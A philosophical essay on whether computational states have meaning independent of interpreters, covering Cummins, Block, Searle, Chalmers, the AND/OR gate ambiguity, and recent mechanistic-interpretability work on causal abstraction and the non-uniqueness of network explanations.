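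William Ramsey, another philosopher, is stricter about the word "representation". In *Demands on a representational theory*, he observes that newer theories of the mind have dropped the symbols of classical programs but still use the term "inner representations" for things that look and act very differently. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) reports that Ramsey thinks the term remains true to the idea only when it refers to the structured representations that the computational theory assumes. Many of the other so-called representations are closer to receptors or links in a causal chain.

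A pressure pad under a surgery's doormat could be an example of a mere link. When somebody steps on it, a switch closes and a bell rings. Weight and electric current fully explain the ringing, though one could also say that the closed switch represents a visitor. Suppose the receptionist plans the day by sliding cards along a board, with one card for each appointment and longer cards for longer appointments. If the last card sticks out past the end, she knows the day will overrun. To explain why this method works, we have to mention that the cards stand for appointments and that their lengths match the appointments' lengths. A scheduling program's internal states might count as representations for the same reason. But the cards mean appointments only because the receptionist uses them that way. Ramsey's question can separate representations from mere causes without showing whose meanings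 they are.

### Calculators and a table of conversations

An adding machine is easy to describe as reasoning, though few people think it does. From the premises that the first number is 2 and the second is 3, it follows that the sum is 5. The machine takes key presses that stand for what the premises state and produces a display that stands for what the conclusion states. On this description, every adder is an inference engine. Kukla (1992), in *Cognitive models and representation*, objected more generally that Cummins's account cannot explain what distinguishes cognitive systems from non-cognitive ones. Cummins wants representation to be exactly the same in both. He calls cognition "very sexy computation and representation", but he still needs a way to tell which computations count as cognition.

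A better test of reasoning would require more than a single correct step. Cummins says that a cognitive system's behaviour is rational relative to its inputs and internal states, and rational people take back conclusions when they learn that the grounds for them were false. If Mrs Jones's recorded allergy turns out to be a clerical error, a sensible doctor will stop treating it as a reason to avoid amoxicillin. If somebody adds a string to the surgery machine meaning that the record was wrong, B stays in its memory because no rule removes it. A better program would withdraw B, along with anything else that depended on A. This is a real improvement, and an adding machine can do nothing like it. But programs can have this ability to different degrees, and there is no obvious point at which a program that writes strings becomes one that reasons.

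Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, described an imaginary machine that suggests good performance may not be enough for real reasoning, however much it improves. The machine's programmers list every conversation a person could have with it in, say, an hour, and choose a sensible reply for each point in each conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in this table and gives the reply stored beside it. For an hour, nobody could distinguish it from an intelligent person. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence, and that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

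If someone tells this machine that Mrs Jones is allergic to penicillin, it replies that she should avoid amoxicillin, so an inferential description fits its inputs and outputs but not the process between them. If a technician altered the reply stored for that one conversation, the machine would go wrong only there. A user who began with "Good morning" before mentioning the allergy would still get the right advice. In the rule-following machine, erasing A stops every conclusion that depends on it. An investigator could run both tests and count the changed outputs without interpreting any of the strings. People on both sides can therefore check whether one stored token contributes to many conclusions.

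Nobody could build Block's table, because it would need too many entries. Haugeland works out the numbers for chess, where a player has about 32 legal options at each turn. Two players can therefore make one move each in roughly a thousand ways, and a typical game of forty such exchanges can go about 10<sup>120</sup> ways. By comparison, fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds have passed since the universe began. A conversation in which the user could make any of a thousand remarks at each of forty turns would have just as many possibilities, and real people have far more than a thousand things to say.

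So a real machine that talks sensibly for a long time about unexpected subjects is not using a complete table. It must produce its replies from something much more compact, and that takes some internal organization. Block's machine counts against defining understanding by behaviour, but much less against using behaviour as evidence of it. A system might still have stored answers to well-known riddles and work out the rest, which is a good reason to change the details of a riddle before asking it.

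### Judgement without stated reasons

If cognition requires premises from which a conclusion follows, some skilled human judgement may not count as cognition. An experienced nurse can tell at a glance that a man in the waiting room is seriously ill. If asked how she knew, she may mention his colour or the way he is sitting, but she can't be sure that those were her premises. Cummins doubted that anyone could turn people's rules about clothes into a program with a person's sense of what to wear, and the same doubt applies to the nurse's skill. Even so, most people would trust her judgement over anything the surgery machine wrote.

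One could defend the criterion by supposing that the nurse reasons without noticing. Haugeland distinguishes an algorithm, which guarantees a result, from a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb. A chess program can follow its heuristics perfectly and still play badly because the heuristics are clumsy. He mentions that human intuition may consist of unconscious heuristics, but says that psychologists dispute this. If the nurse's judgement works this way, a description of her as making inferences could be true. But that description would be a hypothesis about her brain, and being able to make up suitable premises afterwards is hardly any evidence for it.

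A less demanding standard would be how the nurse responds to reasons. She should reconsider if she hears that the man has just run up three flights of stairs, but not if she hears that he came by bus. An investigator can test this without finding her premises. Someone still has to decide which facts should change her mind, and another experienced nurse would probably judge that better than a logician.

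Turing's standard of indistinguishability from a human would count the nurse as reasoning. It would also count Block's machine until its table ran out. But it would exclude anything that reasoned well in an inhuman way, such as a visitor from another planet who never forgot a number and so could be told apart from a human within minutes. Cummins, borrowing Block's phrase, calls reliance on this standard a kind of "biological chauvinism".

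Looking at internal organization deals with the table and is fairer to the visitor, but it is hard to know where to look. Haugeland points out that a physical object can be several machines at once, because programmers make one machine imitate another, sometimes through several layers. At the lowest level, a chess computer may only move bits around. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that nothing in it compares moves, although it does so a few layers up. In a classical program, the programmer can say which layer holds the facts and rules. Nobody designed such layers into the finished state of a trained neural network, so an investigator has to find out whether there are any.

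### Inferential roles in language models

A language model learns from text, without developers writing out rules of inference, to continue "Rex is a dog, so Rex is" with "an animal" rather than "a fish". This invites an inferentialist reading of such models. Inferentialism is the view that an expression gets its meaning from its role in inferences. On this view, knowing what "dog" means is largely knowing what follows from calling something a dog and what would justify doing so. If a model's tokens take part in the same inferences as people's words, an inferentialist can say that they have meanings too, even though the model has had no contact with dogs.

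The view is older than language models. Cummins discusses it as conceptual-role semantics, the doctrine that a mental state has its content because of the part it plays in processes such as inference. Students often complain that the theory takes the idea of a cognitive process for granted. The standard technical answer is to define all the states together by their causal relations to one another and to the system's inputs and outputs, without mentioning meaning. Cummins accepts this answer but thinks the complaint has some merit. The definition picks out whatever network of relations humans turn out to have and identifies one position in it as the thought of a cat, but it does not explain why occupying a position in a network should amount to having a meaning.

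This is a particular problem for language models, because their network of relations comes from human writing. A sceptic can accept that a model has reproduced the network very accurately and still argue that the meaning belongs to the writers, not the model.

Similar disputes took place over earlier programs. In the foreword to *Epistemology and Cognition*, Fetzer (1991) introduces an exchange about William Rapaport's defence of a purely syntactic account of meaning against the Chinese room. Neal Jahren objected that the defence assumed what it had to prove, that people handle language the way a computer would. In the same volume, Yorick Wilks criticized Drew McDermott's logic-based work on representing knowledge for relying too heavily on networks of inferential relations. Jahren's objection applies to language models with little change. The inferentialist needs the premise that human words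 get their meaning from inferential relations, and no result from a model can establish that.

An inferentialist also has to say which relations count. In a language model, the word "penicillin" affects what comes next partly through what follows from a drug's being penicillin, and partly through its spelling and the phrases that usually accompany it. The inferentialist wants to count only the first kind of effect. Cummins warns that these effects cannot be identified as the ones a token has because of its content, since the theory is supposed to define content. An investigator who used the meaning of a model's output to sort it into inferences and mere habits would be assuming the interpretation under test.

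Using invented words partly avoids this problem. Suppose the investigator tells a model that dorvane, a made-up drug, belongs to the penicillin family, and then asks whether Mrs Jones can take it. If the model warns against it, the reason can't be that the name often appeared beside warnings in its training text, because the name is invented. The investigator could repeat the trial with hundreds of invented names and families, and a clerk who knew no English could score the answers from a list prepared in advance. Consistent success would show that the model's steps follow the general pattern of an inference. Someone who shares Searle's view could accept all this and still insist that the pattern counts as inference only for a reader.

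Schweizer argues in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* that representational content is extrinsic to computation. Searle would take this as a reason to deny that computing is thinking, but Schweizer concludes that anyone who believes cognition is computation should stop treating content as the mark of the mental. If he is right, a language model's lack of original content does not by itself exclude it from cognition. But a conclusion can be mistaken only if it is about something, so it is hard to see what would make one of the model's steps a piece of reasoning and not merely a change of state.

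### Understanding and consciousness

The man in the Chinese room is conscious, and the example is persuasive largely because we imagine being him. The characters look like squiggles to him, and he never experiences seeing what one means. He also lacks the ability to act on what they mean. If somebody passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up its shapes in the rule book and stay where he was. Either lack could be the reason for saying that he does not understand, and each leads to a different requirement for a machine.

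People can do intelligent things without attending to them. A driver deep in conversation may stop at a red light and not remember it a minute later. This suggests that understanding a signal does not require a conscious experience every time, but it doesn't show that something that had never been conscious could understand one, because the driver is a conscious person who once learned what red lights mean. Those who think understanding consists of abilities will regard the driver's history as one way of acquiring them, and see no reason why a machine could not acquire them differently. Their opponents hold that a meaning has to be present in someone's conscious experience before anyone can be said to understand it.

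If reasoning requires consciousness, checking whether a machine reasons involves checking whether it is conscious. Haugeland describes an older form of this difficulty. Thoughts seem to be unobservable because they are essentially subjective, whereas electrons are too small to see and distant galaxies are too far away. A language model's statement that it is conscious would not help much, since that would be another string of tokens to interpret. If reasoning requires only certain abilities, the note about the fire is a better test than questions about hamburgers. An investigator can put an important warning among the papers a system is processing and see whether it changes what the system does next, without having any view about what the system experiences.

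## How many interpretations fit the same machine

An investigator who finds an interpretation that fits everything a machine does has learned something about the machine, but not necessarily what its tokens mean, because a different interpretation might fit just as well. More than one interpretation fits even the simplest parts of a computer.

### One gate with two truth tables

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. One kind of gate has two inputs, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. Most engineers would let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0, but someone could adopt the opposite convention.

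| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high voltage counts as 1, as is usual, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low voltage counts as 1 instead, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Measuring the voltages gives no reason to prefer either reading, since both are translations of the same four rows of input and output voltages.

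Whether we call the gate AND or OR makes no practical difference as long as its connections to the outside world stay the same. Suppose wires connect it to a patient's record and a warning light in the doctor's surgery. The first input is high when the patient is allergic to penicillin, the second is high when the doctor prescribes it, and a high output turns on the light. "Warn if she is allergic and the doctor has prescribed it" is the same policy as "Don't warn if she is not allergic or the doctor has not prescribed it". But a clinic that used low voltages for allergies, prescriptions and warnings could install an identical gate, and there it would give a warning if either condition held.

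Building gates into a larger circuit does not narrow the choice to one interpretation. A standard binary adder takes 01 and 01, which stand for one and one, and produces 010, which stands for two. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout, the same voltages represent inputs of 10 and 10 and an output of 101, so two and two give five. Similarly, 01 and 10 giving 011 becomes 10 and 01 giving 100, so two and one give four. Under the swapped labels, the circuit computes x + y + 1 for every pair of inputs. This reading is less convenient than the usual one, but it is also valid.

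### Cummins's search for a restriction

Cummins saw that his account needed some limit on what counts as an interpretation. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he considers allowing any one-to-one mapping, which pairs each item with exactly one partner, but rejects this as much too liberal. A one-to-one mapping exists between addition and multiplication, so every adding machine would automatically also be a multiplying machine. Yet it took work to design calculators that could multiply as well as add.

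Suppose a mapping interprets an adding calculator's display as showing products. If someone enters 2 and 2, the display shows 4, and the product is four. If they enter 1 and 3, the display shows 4 again, but the product is three. So 4 must mean four in the first case and three in the second, and the reader can find out which only by multiplying the numbers entered. Cummins calls this cheating, because the reader needs some other way to multiply and doesn't use the display at all.

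Cummins next considers requiring an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure. He argues that this excludes multiplication because it differs in structure from addition. For example, multiplying by zero always gives zero, but no number has a similar effect on sums. However, x + y is isomorphic to 2π(x + y), so someone could multiply every displayed number by 2π and read 5 as 10π. Cummins objects that the machine computes only x + y, and that the multiplication by 2π happens in the interpretation.

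An adding machine can even be interpreted as multiplying, though only some numbers. Suppose we read every figure n as 2<sup>n</sup>. The keys 2 and 3 then stand for four and eight, and the display 5 stands for thirty-two, their product. On this reading, the machine correctly multiplies powers of two, and the reader still has to look at the display to get the answer. Slide rules work on the same principle, since they add lengths to multiply numbers, and people accept them as a legitimate way to multiply.

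This is why Cummins requires a "direct" interpretation, which leaves the computing to the machine. He considers two rules that might define directness: the interpretation should not have the desired function built into it, and it should not ignore the display. He finds a way around each. For the first, since any real machine has a limited range, someone could write out a huge table of what every display means after every sequence of presses, and a reader could then look up products without calculating them. For the second, a trivial change to the multiplication mapping, such as a rule that the display 5 means "no answer", would force the reader to check the display every time.

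Some good interpretations also take effort. An adding machine that works in base three displays 100 for 12 + 11, which means five plus four is nine. People used to base ten might find the translation as hard as the addition, but Cummins doesn't want to disqualify the machine for that. He suggests that directness should depend on how complex the mapping is, not on how hard a reader finds it, but he leaves the definition to others. He believes a definition must exist because the standard explanation of how adding machines add is correct and depends on it. That argument is reasonable for anyone who already agrees that the machine adds regardless of how people regard it, but it gives Searle, who doesn't agree, no reason to change his mind.

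Directness would not remove every unwanted reading either. Cummins imagines a function exactly like addition, except that Richard Nixon takes the place of the number five, so two plus three is Nixon and Nixon plus one is six. If someone reads the display 5 as Nixon, the calculator gets every sum right. Cummins answers that the display doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon, and that only a contrived function connects them. But nothing happens to the number five either. If tracking a number only means that the sums come out right, the display tracks Nixon too. Cummins concedes that he has no general account of what makes such a function a bad target for simulation.

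### Adding a purpose or an environment

Cummins thinks that we add no new constraint on a token's meaning by looking at how the rest of the system uses it and choosing the interpretation that matches the job the process does. A computer uses the result of one step only by making it the input to another. The investigator then has a larger computation to interpret, and although fewer interpretations will fit it, there will still be more than one. In the warning circuit, for example, if the AND gate feeds other gates, the investigator can reverse the convention for those as well.

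Others look for the purpose outside the computation, in what a device or an organism has done successfully in the past. Cummins replies with the example of a robot that collects trash. Its internal states can be interpreted as representing events around it, such as a can rolling across the floor, or as representing the values of a numerical function with the same structure. The robot's wiring and movements are the same on either interpretation, so it will be equally good at picking up trash. Success can favour one physical structure over another, but it can't favour one of these interpretations over the other, because both apply to the same structure.

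He also does not think it helps to include the floor and the can in the system. The interpretation must then cover both the robot and its environment, which makes a suitable one harder to find, but if any exist, there will still be many. People who hope the environment will settle which interpretation is correct seem to assume that the environment has one best description. Mechanics and thermodynamics describe the robot and the room in the same terms, but they have no terms for cats or shirts.

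Unlike a number, however, a can reflects light into the robot's camera. This is a good reason to prefer the interpretation in terms of trash, and Cummins's argument from structure alone doesn't rebut it. But the light and the lamp it came from also affect the camera, so someone who appeals to causes still has to explain why the robot's state represents the can rather than the light or the lamp.

### Whether a rock can run a program

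The philosopher Hilary Putnam and, separately, Searle went further and argued that, under loose mappings, almost any object runs almost any program. Searle said, for example, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

For example, suppose a simple program controls a traffic light that alternates between red and green, and a rock is slowly warming in the sun.

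| Minute | Temperature of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 °C | red |
| 2 | 15.1 °C | green |
| 3 | 15.2 °C | red |
| 4 | 15.3 °C | green |

We let 15.0 and 15.2 degrees count as red, and 15.1 and 15.3 as green. The rock then goes through the states of the program in the right order, and each state helps cause the next. A longer list would work for a longer program, as long as the rock never returned to exactly the same condition.

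Goel (1991), in *Notationality and the Information Processing Mind*, raises the concern that if a computer's states have content only because a programmer assigns it, people could assign content to any system that changes over time. It would then be hard to see how content could explain what computers do.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that Putnam and Searle's arguments treat a program as a single sequence of overall states and put very few requirements on the mapping. The philosopher David Chalmers argued against both assumptions. A system that runs a program must also be able to follow it in circumstances that never arise, just as an adding machine must be able to add numbers that nobody enters. The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had kept it at 15.1 degrees for another minute, it would have gone from green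 to green, which the program doesn't allow.

Chalmers noticed that a rock could pass if someone attached a clock that runs in any weather and a dial with several starting positions. Each position begins a different sequence of states, and we can label every sequence to suit the program. So he also required each component of the program's state to have its own counterpart in the physical system, and the causes and effects among those counterparts to match the program's rules. A word processor that holds a thousand letters needs a separate physical part for each letter, and it must be possible to change one part without changing the others. A rock is very unlikely to have parts organised like this.

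This is a convincing answer to the claim that walls run WordStar. It doesn't help with the AND gate, which has exactly the parts that either convention's truth table requires and would give the correct output in all four cases under both. Chalmers's conditions can show that a computer is running a certain word processor without settling what the letters in a document mean. They also require "suitable" parts, and people who disagree about an interpretation may disagree about which parts are suitable.

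Goel argues that only a restricted class of systems, which he calls physical notational systems, can do computational information processing. The class is based on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's theory of notation, which roughly requires that it be clear which symbol each physical state belongs to and what each symbol stands for. He argues that Cummins's account relies on most of the same restrictions. But a gate with clearly distinct high and low voltages seems to qualify on either reading. Like Sloman, Goel allows that causal links can fix what a symbol refers to inside a computer, but he says the programmer generally fixes what it refers to outside the computer.

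### Matching algorithms to neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, meet the same difficulty with much better access. They can read any number inside a network and change it to see what happens. Geiger and colleagues propose to define what it is for a network to implement an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on both agree under a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's. In symbols,

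τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>).

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level algorithm. The intervention i changes something in the network, and ω translates it into a change to the algorithm. Run gives the result of letting each continue after the change, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation. Cummins's formula for the adding machine compared only presses and displays, whereas this one also requires agreement after someone alters an intermediate step.

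One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can run it on two matching pairs, where the correct answer is "yes". The researcher then replaces the values that supposedly stand for "the first pair matches" with the values from a run in which that pair differed. The algorithm would now answer "no", so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

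In a small network built by hand, the researcher can see which units hold the relevant information. One unit subtracts the second shape's code from the first, another does the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. If the codes are 1 and 0, the units hold 1 and 0, but if the codes are equal, both units hold 0. The researcher can therefore map "these two units are equal" to "the pair matches". Trained networks usually spread the information over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match this algorithm to a trained network by grouping its units. They succeeded when they first rotated the space of possible values so that the relevant directions lined up with its axes. A rotation is a linear map, so each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones.

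If the mapping may include a translation of this sort, someone has to decide how complicated the translation can be. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one part compares the first pair of shapes, but nothing uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and no part holds the result of comparing the second pair. A researcher can still calculate that result from the first comparison and the final answer, because the two comparisons agree if the answer is "yes" and differ if it is "no". A mapping that includes this calculation makes the circuit match the algorithm with two comparisons, but it does so by supplying a step the circuit lacks, as did the mapping that turned an adder into a multiplier.

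### What unrestricted mappings can find

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the translation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer of the network. It also assumes that every layer has states that would produce each possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it in order. Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but accept that some networks may break them.

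This result is possible because, if a hidden state still identifies the input it came from, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. Such a mapping is roughly equivalent to Cummins's huge table. The paper describes this as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular examples so closely that the result need not apply to anything else.

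The proof only shows that such maps exist, so the researchers also tried to find them. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs until it was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm with two comparisons was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then. With more flexible, non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% on an untrained network with random settings. However, an algorithm that begins by copying the first shape scored about 50% with every kind of map, and the researchers suspected that their maps were not powerful enough to find it.

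The next experiment used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. After a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the repeated name and gives the other one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The match was perfect in models with random parameters.

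An untrained model is unlikely to keep track of who gave away the mango. It is much more likely that the researchers' maps learned to do this during their own training. A further experiment supports this explanation, because a map's accuracy was low when the researchers tested it on names that were not in its training examples.

Despite the proof, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is very contrived, because the mapping would in principle give a researcher complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. This might satisfy someone who only wants to control a network. If "implements" is that permissive, though, implementing an algorithm is very weak evidence that a network's states mean what the algorithm's steps mean.

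### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Rival interpretations can arise even without contrived mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation under the field's usual criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One method is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. An internal unit might stand for "both inputs are 1" in the first method, but the second method doesn't use that condition.

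The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently from layer to layer. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all. The researchers also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with 159 different mappings between them and the network.

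Larger networks had more interpretations. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. These results fit Cummins's expectation that added complexity makes interpretations harder to find but does not narrow them to one.

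These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, which the researchers considered trivial. The ambiguity between AND and OR would add to the counts.

These are toy networks, and real language models might be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more unit than a completely different one.

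Whether it matters that a network has more than one valid explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only needs to predict or control a network could use whichever explanation is convenient. Uniqueness matters more to someone checking a system's account of itself. If a system reports that one of its units stands for "both inputs are on", one explanation may confirm the report while another, which fits equally well, contradicts it.

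Two more recent papers find that the formal definitions are similarly loose. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm need not be unique.

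### Who sets the limits on a mapping

Most researchers avoid the worst of these results by allowing only linear maps. This restriction serves the same purpose as Cummins's directness, because a weighted sum leaves most of the computing to the network, and it is much more precise than anything he offered. Whether it makes an interpretation independent of observers depends on why researchers adopt it.

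The best reason to look for linear encodings is that a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the values it receives, so it can easily use information encoded linearly. This reason depends on how the network works, not on what its users find natural. But networks don't necessarily encode everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence, which a strictly linear search could miss.

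Comparing trained and untrained networks gives another reason that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained. A map that works just as well before a network has learned anything is like the reading of the calculator that works with a dead screen. This pattern inclined Sutter and colleagues to favour linear representation, but they said they could not justify this formally. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that even those maps had learned part of the task.

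Linear maps can also make an unused feature appear to affect a model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Someone adds a unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connections to anything later in the model. Suppose this unit holds −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while the value that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A researcher who has rotated the axes by 45 degrees may treat a mixture of the two values as a single variable. If the researcher replaces the mixture from a sentence about a man with the mixture from a sentence about a woman, half of the difference of 6 between the gender values goes into the value that controls the verb. That value rises from −1 to 2, and the model switches from "is"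 to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although the added unit has no effect when the model runs normally. The paper reports finding spurious features of this kind in real models, using a restricted class of linear maps, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the algorithm with two comparisons, the child should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. Likewise, a good interpretation of a network should help predict how it handles inputs that weren't used to find the interpretation. Even someone who rejects the interpretation can record whether the prediction succeeds. But someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task, and Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends partly on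 its users' goals and interests. An interpretation that fails on new inputs may still correctly describe how the network handles the old ones.

None of these limits would settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. Swapping 0 and 1 only means subtracting each value from 1, and a mapping can hardly be simpler. Both readings of the gate apply to every new input, and both fail if a technician replaces the gate with one that behaves at random. Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that the inputs and outputs already have content when they explain how an intermediate step gets its own. On that assumption, a state in the middle of the network can represent "the faces match" because of its place between pictures of faces and an answer. If a person assigned the contents at both ends, the content in the middle depends on that person too, however strictly the researchers limit the mapping.

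## Whether a system can fix the meaning of its own tokens by stipulation

If a person supplies the meanings of a computation's inputs and outputs, one way to remove the person is to let the machine assign those meanings. A program could keep a glossary of its own states, or a language model could output an English definition of one of its vectors. Declaring a meaning is called stipulation. Mathematicians do it when they write "let x be the distance travelled", and they need no evidence for it. It is less clear that stipulation can give a token a meaning inside a working system.

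### Galileo's areas

In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins distinguishes a stipulated interpretation, which someone declares, from a proper one, under which the tokens track what they are said to represent. His main example is a diagram Galileo used to study motion. One line stands for time, a perpendicular line stands for speed, and the area they enclose stands for the distance travelled.

A ball starts from rest and gains 2 metres per second of speed every second, so after 4 seconds it is moving at 8 metres per second. In the diagram, its motion is a triangle with a base of 4 and a height of 8, so the area is ½ × 4 × 8 = 16. A second ball that rolls at a steady 4 metres per second for the same time gives a 4 by 4 rectangle, whose area is also 16. Both balls travel 16 metres. If the accelerating ball keeps going until 8 seconds have passed, its triangle has a base of 8 and a height of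 16, so the area is 64 and the ball has travelled 64 metres.

Galileo declared that areas stand for distances. Cummins thinks this is true because geometry constrains the areas in the same way as the laws of motion constrain the distances, not because Galileo declared it. If Galileo had declared that the triangle's area stood for the ball's final speed, he would have been wrong, because between 4 and 8 seconds the speed only doubles while the area becomes four times as large.

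One objection is that a misrepresentation is still a representation. A map that puts a lake in the wrong place still shows the lake, because blue stands for water in the key. If so, the declaration determines what a token is about, and the facts determine only whether it is accurate. Cummins replies that this treats representation too much like speech, in which a speaker first picks something out and then says something about it. A token in a computer has no such first step, because what it s-represents, or represents by simulation, depends on the processes that use it. He adds that Galileo's geometry fit mechanics imperfectly but so much better than its competitors that people say he misrepresented motion slightly, not that he failed to represent it.

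The map is a good counterexample only if somebody reads the key. The people who use the map agree that blue means water, and under that agreement it still means water where the map is wrong. The content of the blue patch is therefore a clear case of derived intentionality. A robot that steered by the colours without ever consulting the key would not be part of that agreement, and what blue meant to the robot would depend on whether it avoided the blue areas or drove into them.

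### A program with its own glossary

The label "K-clubs" in Cummins's bridge program is also a stipulation, and it can fail even though every English-speaking player knows what it is supposed to mean. Suppose the program lists the cards in an opponent's hand and is meant to cross each one off when she plays it, but a mistake in the code makes it cross off "Q-clubs" when she plays the king and "K-clubs" when she plays the queen. If the rest of the program works from this list, "K-clubs" tracks the queen. If the mistake instead made the program cross off cards at random, "K-clubs" would track no card.

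Now suppose the programmer adds a glossary to the program's memory, with an entry that pairs "K-clubs" with "king of clubs", and the program prints this entry whenever somebody asks what the symbol means. The program has then stipulated an interpretation of its own token, but the entry is just as false as the programmer's label was. If the playing routines never read the glossary, an engineer could change the entry to "ace of spades" and the program would play every hand as before. A system's stipulation about its own tokens can therefore be false, just as anyone else's can.

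A declaration is better able to fix what a token refers to when the machine acts on it. If a programmer declares a variable called "clubs_left", the software that translates the program reserves a place in memory and sends every later use of the name there. The declaration can hardly be wrong about which place the name refers to, because the machine makes it true. But whether the number stored there is the number of clubs left depends on the rest of the program, not on the name.

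### The 1983 panel

AI researchers debated the question at their main international conference, in a panel titled *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols* (Sloman, McDermott et al., 1983). Sloman and McDermott were joined by William Woods, Brian Cantwell Smith and Patrick Hayes.

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a robot as a formal system with sensors at one end and effectors, such as motors, at the other. When a car approaches, the sensors put the expression CAR-COMING into the system. The system infers that it should jump and sends the expression JUMP to the effectors, and the robot jumps. Nothing in the system needs to know what these expressions mean. McDermott thought the robot coped with the world because its expressions have an interpretation that meets three conditions:

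- **Input:** the expressions that the sensors produce are usually true.
- **Inference:** the system tends to derive true expressions from true ones.
- **Output:** the effectors tend to perform the actions that the interpretation assigns to the expressions they receive.

McDermott knew that other interpretations exist, such as one in which CAR-COMING means that rice pudding is present and the expression for "I should jump" means that his mother is standing on her head. But the robot produces CAR-COMING on streets with no pudding, and his mother does not stand on her head whenever it does so. McDermott expected every robot to have a "standard sound interpretation" that meets the conditions, probably with many slightly different variants, which he set aside as unimportant. The variants matter more to someone checking what a token means, because "a car is coming" and "a large object is coming"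 would usually be true together on a busy road, and either would be a good reason to jump.

McDermott insisted that the interpretation of a robot's symbols is outside the robot's head. A component meant to contain the symbols' meanings would only contain more symbols, he said, unless the robot was something more mystical than a computer. So the interpretation doesn't help the robot work, and theorists use it to explain why the robot succeeds.

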